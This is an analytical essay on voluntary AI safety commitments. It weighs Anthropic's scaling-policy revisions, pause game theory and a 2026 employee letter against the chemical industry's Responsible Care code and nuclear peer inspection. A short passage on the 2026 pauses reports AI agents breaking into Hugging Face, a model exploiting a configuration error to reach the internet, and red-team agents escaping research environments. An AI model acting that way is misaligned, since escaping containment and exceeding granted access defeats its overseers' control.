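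Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself not to change course later, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold the company to it.

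The critics have the better case on the wording. Version 1.0 contains the sentence "We commit to pause training", followed by the condition that would trigger the pause. Its only exception for competitors covered an imminent global catastrophe. Karnofsky's description fits the text from October 2024 onwards much better than the earlier text that made the policy famous.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other developers, many of whom modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding any transparency. They also think a real pause would have credibly signalled danger, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies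 deployment would not get the same reaction.

They still accepted the change, somewhat reluctantly. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote to carry on anyway, which would have tempted the company to play down the added risk. They preferred dropping the promise openly to either option. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they already thought likely. But in that case, the promise was weakest in the one situation it was written for.

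### Why a promise made alone is fragile

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
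| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather slow down together, and get 3 each, than race together and get 1 each. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race. If A promises to slow down regardless, B still races and A gets 0, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared.

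A conditional pledge binds each developer only while it sees the other keeping the same pledge. Suppose that a developer who secretly races has a chance *p* of getting caught, and that both then race. The cheat gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does, so on average it gets

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the pledge yields a payoff of 3, while cheating yields 4 − 3*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of detection. Keeping the pledge is therefore better only if *p* is more than one third. If the chance of detection is 20%, cheating yields 3.4 and the pledge fails. At 50%, cheating yields 2.5, and both developers do better by keeping the pledge. The threat to race in response to cheating is also believable, because a developer that discovers its rival is racing would want to race anyway.

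Even with good monitoring, A still does best by racing if it expects B to cheat from the start. Each needs some reason to think the other will slow down first or follow if it does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has this difficulty, because Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted that policy and none had a clear lead, they could all wait for each other to strengthen their safeguards.

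The one-third figure depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. A developer that believes the winner will dominate the world economy may therefore need near-certain detection before it can rely on a rival's promise.

False accusations also weaken the case for keeping the pledge. If two honest developers have a 20% chance of a false alarm that sets them both racing, keeping the pledge is worth only 2.6 on average, and *p* has to exceed about 47%. A pledge is less likely to hold with more developers. If each of five has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%. In the game, detected cheating is always caught in time, but in practice the cheater might already have an unbeatable lead by then.

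### When commitments beat compulsory rules

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a related race using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Developers in their model compete over a short period for supremacy in some field of AI, and may take safety risks to get ahead. The researchers compared having an authority punish all such risk-taking with a voluntary scheme in which developers choose either to act independently or to make a binding agreement to act safely. Developers who break the agreement face a sanction from their peers or from an institution.

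Punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm because some risks are worth taking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skipping a safety check lets a developer work 50% faster but might ruin the project. If the chance of ruin is 20%, the faster approach produces more on average (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, against 1 for the careful one), and a blanket penalty would hold back useful work. If the chance is 50%, the average falls to 0.75 and caution is better, though a developer might still rush to beat a careful rival. An authority that can't tell these two cases apart will sometimes punish developers for taking worthwhile risks.

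Han and colleagues found that commitments backed by sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered for a short race. So their case for commitments over compulsory rules is strongest where the rules would punish risk-taking that does more good than harm. A regulator that knew which risks were dangerous and penalised only those would presumably remove much of this advantage.

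The result gives little support to the pledges AI companies have made, because it depends on sanctions, and the White House, Seoul and Anthropic promises had none. Another problem is that, while a developer might reasonably gamble with its own project, most victims of a catastrophe would be people who had no part in the agreement.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 867 of them gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jared Kaplan,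 a co-founder of Anthropic. The total soon reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances, but they did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

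The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* sums up the developers' argument that no single company or country can slow things down alone. If that is right, a slowdown needs verification, because each side would have to see whether the others were slowing down too. In the game above, this means raising *p*. Fudan University summarises a plan for a pause of this kind, in which well-funded laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, under the same conditions and subject to effective verification.

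A promise to pause or slow automated research could be especially hard to check. A very large training run needs a lot of hardware for a long time, but a company could probably look for better training methods with far fewer outward signs.

The letter is good evidence that concern about speed reaches the top of these companies, but signing it did not oblige anyone to slow down. According to Axios, slowing down is difficult because roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and because American companies and officials fear that doing so alone would hand the lead to China. Even so, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday that September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

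### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work on their own in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

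OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming.

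OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day pause had ended 22 days earlier. A competitor that had agreed to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would have been relying on out-of-date information for three weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

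Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted the industry to slow down, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay moves pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, that smaller-scale research would continue, and that the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

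Anthropic voluntarily held back a flagship model nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This counts against the simplest version of the game, in which a developer never slows down alone, because real companies have other reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents were breaking out of its own systems, and fixing that was in its interest whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's delay is more surprising because no incident prompted it, though it followed months of public pressure and came less than two weeks after the company raised about $81 billion on the stock market.

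These interruptions were also short, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. They show that a developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a year's delay while a competitor caught up. Amodei himself argued that only legislation could make the whole industry comply.

### Oaths by individual engineers

Some people prefer pledges by individual engineers to pledges by companies. In *The Future Computed* (2018), the Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for AI developers. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, drafted one the same year by adapting a modern version of the doctors' oath.

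A 2018 experiment suggests that words alone may do little to change behavior. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios with ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, when deciding. Those participants did not choose observably differently from a control group.

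The experiment doesn't rule out that an oath could work, because the decisions were hypothetical and participants read a code rather than swearing an oath in front of colleagues. But doctors can also lose their licences for misconduct, whereas most software engineers don't need a licence to work. An engineer who refuses to help with a dangerous training run risks her job, and her employer can usually give the task to someone else.

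Protection for staff who object might help more than an oath. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that gives employees more ways to report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy and bars retaliation against them. These protections help only if the conduct employees object to violates the scaling policy. Under the 2023 text, an employee could have reported the company for continuing to train a model without the required safeguards. Since February 2026, an employee may have no breach to report if the missing safeguard is one that Anthropic has reclassified as an industry recommendation.

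## The chemical industry's code of conduct, before and after outside certification

The AI pledges are a few years old, and nobody has measured whether signing one makes a company's models safer. The American chemical industry has had a code of conduct, Responsible Care, since 1989. Federal law also requires chemical plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic substance they release, whether or not their owners follow the code. Researchers have used these reports to compare members with non-members over many years, and to examine what happened after outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005.

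### Bhopal and the origins of the code

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the number of deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000 and calls the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's chairman said it was an issue for the whole industry, and it soon affected other companies. Insurers, for instance, became reluctant to cover anything to do with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

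*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation. A vice president of Dow Chemical said that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer from someone else's accident.

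The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, was the natural body to respond because its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. They ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and from then on a company had to adopt the code to belong to the association.

### What members had to do

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered:

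- informing local communities about risks and preparing for emergencies
- preventing pollution
- running chemical processes safely
- protecting employees' health and safety
- distributing chemicals
- looking after products once they reach customers

The codes specified which procedures companies had to set up, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement either by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Frontier AI developers kept a similar freedom when they agreed in Seoul to set their own risk thresholds.

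Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. In one publication, the association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they kept reporting progress. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for violations of the law.

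The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code. But King and Lenox found that it had never done so, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement, and partly because the association wanted to keep its members. Barnett and King mention later reports that it disciplined some companies for lax behaviour, but do not say how.

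### The free-riding problem

A free rider enjoys the reputation a scheme gives its members without bearing the cost of following its rules. Suppose the association's good name is worth $1 million a year to a chemical company, and a serious effort to cut pollution costs $2 million a year. A company that joins and makes the effort loses $1 million a year, while one that joins and does nothing gains $1 million. If outsiders can't tell which members are making the effort, they will give all members the same credit.

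A code may even make careful and careless companies harder to tell apart. King and Lenox argue that without a common code, companies respond to public criticism in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once every company belongs to the same scheme, a careless one can give the same answer as a careful one. If it has an accident, it can use its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice.

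Other researchers thought Responsible Care could work without formal penalties. The association held thousands of meetings, where executives from leading companies could embarrass those who were falling behind. Engineers could learn cheaper ways to reduce waste, and managers might come to see the safety of the surrounding community as part of their job. Both accounts are plausible, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether members will improve faster than non-members.

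### Members against non-members

King and Lenox tested these predictions with reports from 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the researchers weighted the pounds of pollution from each of 246 chemicals using the government's thresholds for reporting spills. A company has to report a spill of one pound of arsenic, but only has to report a spill of isopropyl alcohol at 5,000 pounds, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The researchers then compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

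The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than expected for their size and sector. This looks like adverse selection, where worse performers are more likely to join, although members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

In King and Lenox's main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, they looked only at how each company changed over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

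The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member could truthfully tell its neighbours that it had greatly reduced its pollution since joining, even if non-members had done as well or better. After 1990 non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about their old pace. Non-members may have sped up because the code drew critics' attention to them.

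Lenox said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that he was sceptical of industry self-regulation, though he thought some strategies could solve its problems.

### Separating the code from the companies that join

King and Lenox's main comparison can mislead because companies choose whether to join. The code will look worse than it is if companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to learn from others, and better than it is if companies that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

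Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a company more or less likely to join but has no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, a Dow plant in New Jersey comes under local pressure to clean up. Dow now has less to lose by joining Responsible Care, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed.

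Some invented numbers show how one gets from this to an estimate. Suppose that 60% of the plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to members, compared with 20% of other plants. Suppose also that the first group emits an average of 104 units of pollution and the second 100. The difference of 4 units comes from a difference of 40 percentage points in membership, so the estimated effect of joining is

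4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 units per plant.

This only works if the pressure in New Jersey doesn't affect the Louisiana plant except through the code. If Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then used it at both plants, the researchers would wrongly credit the code with the improvement in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed this was not a significant problem, and checked whether several instruments gave consistent results. For companies with only one plant, they used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

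They also criticised the data behind the earlier study. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in some years from a figure for the change in production, which companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%, compared with an equivalent plant owned by a non-member. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of reductions. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for how much a plant produces, by 15.1%.

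If the code increased pollution, the likeliest explanation is that membership reduced outside pressure on polluters. If regulators inspect members less often, or campaigners leave them alone, those companies have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. The study did not observe this, and the size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found a rise of 7–9% in the intensity of air pollution, but only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the code failed to cut pollution is much stronger than the evidence for any particular increase.

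### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalised at least three.

Members' plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 for non-members, but members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to control those pollutants strictly, so a company that emitted a lot of them would find it cheaper to comply with the code and was more likely to join. Filtering exhaust gases shouldn't itself have much effect on accidents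 such as tank explosions.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the same research, give estimates of what would have happened at members' plants with and without the code:

| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Without the code | With the code | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
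| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first reduction is 69%. It is significant only at the 10% level, which means a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in ten if the code had no effect. The reduction in fatal accidents is not statistically significant.

For plants without the code, the table also gives an estimate of 6.70 for process accidents and accidents involving code-related breaches, but only 4.31 for all accidents. Both can't be right, because the first group is a subset of the second. The researchers estimated each row separately, and the mismatch suggests that the exact figures are not very reliable.

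Their second method gives a smaller effect. They matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked about equally likely to belong to the scheme, and found that the members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. The members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a reduction of roughly 30% from the 2.25 expected without the scheme. Matching only accounts for differences that appear in the data, so it would miss, say, a company's unusually dangerous reactors. The researchers estimate that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

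Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a code might reduce accidents but not pollution because safety is cheaper to improve and pays better. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to focus on safety, and its workers will help because they are the ones who get hurt. Fewer accidents also lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and since the law did not limit emissions of several of the chemicals, a company might get nothing back for the expense.

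The code was quite well suited to getting managers' attention. Plants had to audit their own safety, chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and executives from leading companies pressed the others at regional meetings. Those executives also had a selfish reason to care about an explosion at a competitor's plant, which would make the news and might damage their own companies. They had less reason to worry about a gradual release of chemicals that few people noticed.

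Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that codes work best as a complement to regulation. All the plants they studied, both members' and non-members', were subject to safety and environmental laws, so the results can't show what Responsible Care would have achieved without those laws.

### What outside certification added

Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988. Companies had begun to distance themselves from a programme that gave them little room to improve, and critics doubted members' self-assessments.

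The association announced a new system that year that required certification by independent, accredited auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete audits of its headquarters and plants by the end of 2007. Companies had to renew the certificate every three years. They could choose a combined certificate that also covered the environmental standard ISO 14001, so they didn't need two similar audits.

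This was close to a natural experiment, because the association imposed certification on all its members at about the same time. Researchers could compare the change among members with the change among non-members over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose average emissions fall from 100 to 80 units at members' plants and from 70 to 55 at other plants. Members improved by 20 units and non-members by 15, so researchers would attribute the extra 5 to certification. The other 15 could have come from new technology or stricter laws that affected everyone. The method assumes that without certification, members and non-members would have improved by the same amount.

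Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of their paper, applied this method to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies over the same period. They found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Both teams' results held up when they allowed for the possibility that companies' decisions to join had distorted the comparison.

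The accident result is the weaker of the two, because serious accidents are rare. Li and colleagues had 10,315 yearly observations of plants. If accidents were about as common as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the sample would include only around 130, and a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The change may also have brought benefits that neither study measured, such as better emergency plans.

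But the emissions result makes sense, because the certificates covered management systems. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but they did not require emissions to fall to any particular level. Suppose a company sets a target of cutting emissions by 1% in three years, assigns a manager to it, keeps good records and meets it. An honest auditor can certify that system, even though people living near the plant may not notice any difference in the air.

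A certifier can therefore only make a code as strong as its requirements. Responsible Care's requirements for results were weak, and adding a certifier did not strengthen them. Outside audits might have changed a great deal if the rules had been demanding and members had been lying about following them.

There is some evidence that certifying management systems can work. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study, by King and others, found no correlation between certification and lower emissions. The better results may partly reflect self-selection, since companies choose whether to apply for ISO 14001. Responsible Care, by contrast, required every member to be certified, though a company could avoid this by leaving the association.

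### How one company's accident hurt the others

The chemical industry created the code partly to protect its reputation, and the results for reputation look much better. Reputation spillover is the harm that one member's failure does to the standing of a whole industry or scheme. Barnett and King measured it using the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme.

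For each company, they worked out how its shares normally moved with the stock market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the five days after an accident elsewhere. If the market rose by 1% and a company's shares, which usually rose by the same amount, stayed flat, the company had lost 1% of its expected value.

Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the code came into force. At 1.1%, a company worth $1 billion would lose $11 million because of an accident at another company's plant.

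The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which did less damage to other companies than before. Investors' reactions to these accidents softened as much toward non-members as toward fellow members. Barnett and King compare this to a fence that keeps a company's own accidents in but does not keep other companies' accidents out.

This creates another opportunity for free riding, because a company can stay outside the scheme and still get the protection that members pay for. Barnett and King don't fully explain why companies joined anyway. Very large companies like DuPont have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that paying may be worthwhile for them even if others don't. Chemical companies also buy a lot from one another, so the big ones can press their suppliers to join.

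Barnett and King think the code worked by keeping people informed. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears because the company had been open about its precautions. When an accident happened, members helped each other respond quickly. Barnett and King did not measure any of this communication directly, so this explanation is their interpretation.

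The researchers found no significant effect of the time since Bhopal, so fading memories of the disaster probably don't explain the improvement. A general change in investors' mood probably doesn't either, because it would also have softened their reactions to accidents at non-members' plants, and the improvement was limited to accidents at members' plants.

Responsible Care probably gave investors better grounds for reassurance about explosions than about pollution. If the code really did make members' plants safer, as the accident study of 2013 suggests, investors may have been right to treat an accident at one of them as less of a warning about the rest of the industry. Barnett and King, who wrote before that study, lean towards the view that the code was just good public relations, citing the evidence that members did not improve their environmental performance.

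### How a few members can discredit a scheme

The code limited the damage from members' ordinary accidents, but a shared label can also spread damage from one member to others. If a company that displays the label has a disaster, people may doubt both the label and the other members.

Imagine that someone is 80% confident that a scheme makes its members run their plants properly. If it does, each plant has a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5%. She then hears that a particular member's plant has exploded. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the scheme should fall to

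(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 44%.

She now trusts every member much less because of one plant. If she knew that the scheme covered 100 plants and that this was the only disaster all year, she should become more confident in the scheme, since a useless one would have had about five. This is one reason it helps to tell people about risks in advance. An accident shocks them less if they already know roughly how many to expect.

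Barnett and King's data don't show Responsible Care being discredited in this way. They found no significant difference between how much members and non-members suffered when another member had an accident. But they studied fairly small accidents, typically with a few injuries, and a second Bhopal at a member's plant might have had quite a different effect. The scheme lost credibility more gradually. Barnett and King report that its leadership changed partly because of articles suggesting that it had not reduced members' pollution, and the association introduced certification to try to win back public confidence.

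An association in this position has mixed motives about exposing its weaker members. Expelling a company shows that the association enforces its rules, but it also reveals that a member was breaking them, perhaps for years. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them, without fixing the underlying problem. They suggest leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, who can investigate individual companies and don't share the industry's reputation. They credit the better record of American nuclear operators partly to the regulator that backs up that industry's own inspections.

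Outsiders also need information they can check. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made plants publish their emissions every year, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Wang and colleagues had no such data on AI companies and had to score them on the documents the companies chose to publish.

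## Peer inspection in American nuclear power

American nuclear utilities run a much stricter scheme than Responsible Care. Experienced operators from other companies spend weeks examining a plant and then grade it. The grade affects the owner's insurance premium and is shared with the chief executive of every other nuclear utility, but not with the public.

### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO in detail because the commission was considering whether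 oil companies should copy it.

One company's accident at Three Mile Island hurt every other nuclear company. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that 100 planned plants were cancelled afterwards and that no new licence was issued for 32 years. Companies that depend on each other in this way are called "hostages of each other", after the title of Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes how nuclear safety changed after the accident.

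A careful utility has reason to care about a careless one, because an accident at either could close the whole industry. Suppose there are 26 utilities, each with a 1% chance a year of such an accident. The chance that at least one of them has one in a given year is 23%. A utility that eliminates its own risk only reduces this to 22%. But if one of the other utilities has a 10% chance, the total is 30%, and bringing that utility up to the normal standard cuts it by seven percentage points. It therefore makes sense to lend the worst operator some good engineers, as INPO's members do.

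INPO is voluntary only in a limited sense. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, gives some of the credit for its success to a strong industry leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, according to Wallace, a former utility executive. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority.

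### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors and another third are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watches people work and tests the operators in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two.

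The inspectors compare what they see with performance objectives that INPO writes with the industry's help. These objectives are broad and more demanding than the law. One from the 1980s was that managers should monitor and assess the plant's activities to improve its performance. A plant can't meet that objective by filling in a form, so a lot depends on the inspectors' judgement. INPO can rely on that judgement because many of the inspectors have done the same jobs, and because it pays its own staff industry salaries.

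At the end of an inspection, INPO gives the utility's chief executive its findings and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a 5 means the margin of safety is "substantially reduced". The utility has to say how it will fix each problem, and the next inspection team checks whether it did. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40–50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4.

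Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates the plants that got a 1. This seems to get executives' attention. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units.

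The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage and long outages through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer they own jointly. NEIL charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none has tried.

If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's president takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it hard for the utility to get insurance. INPO had never done this by 2007, which could mean either that the threat is a strong deterrent or that it is empty. A case in which INPO came close to the end of this procedure may help show which explanation is right.

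### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania belonged to Philadelphia Electric and several co-owners. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board a long letter on the history of the plant's problems. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

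INPO's inspectors had found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984. They told the company's leaders that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected headquarters to overrule them. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. The company's executives reacted defensively to the results, so Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power, he also met the company's two top executives in Philadelphia.

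The company responded with improvement programmes, and in the autumn of 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4. Around the end of that year the company put six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's management without success, and then told the NRC what the operators were doing. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

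Operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses in the company's internal investigation also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had correctly identified the plant's attitude problem more than two years earlier. But few operators would fall asleep in front of a visiting inspector, and other people discovered how bad the operators' conduct had become.

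The company was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity while the plant was closed, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by the campaign group TMI-Alert. It still argued that the problems were confined to the plant. Pate told the board's committee in August 1987 that any improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September. In December the company refused to show INPO the witnesses' statements, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

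In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He noted that the plant's staff had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He wanted NEIL, the co-owners and the NRC to have copies. When Austin forwarded the letter, he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned five days later, and the chief executive retired in April. TMI-Alert links both departures to INPO's criticism.

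### What INPO could do without the regulator

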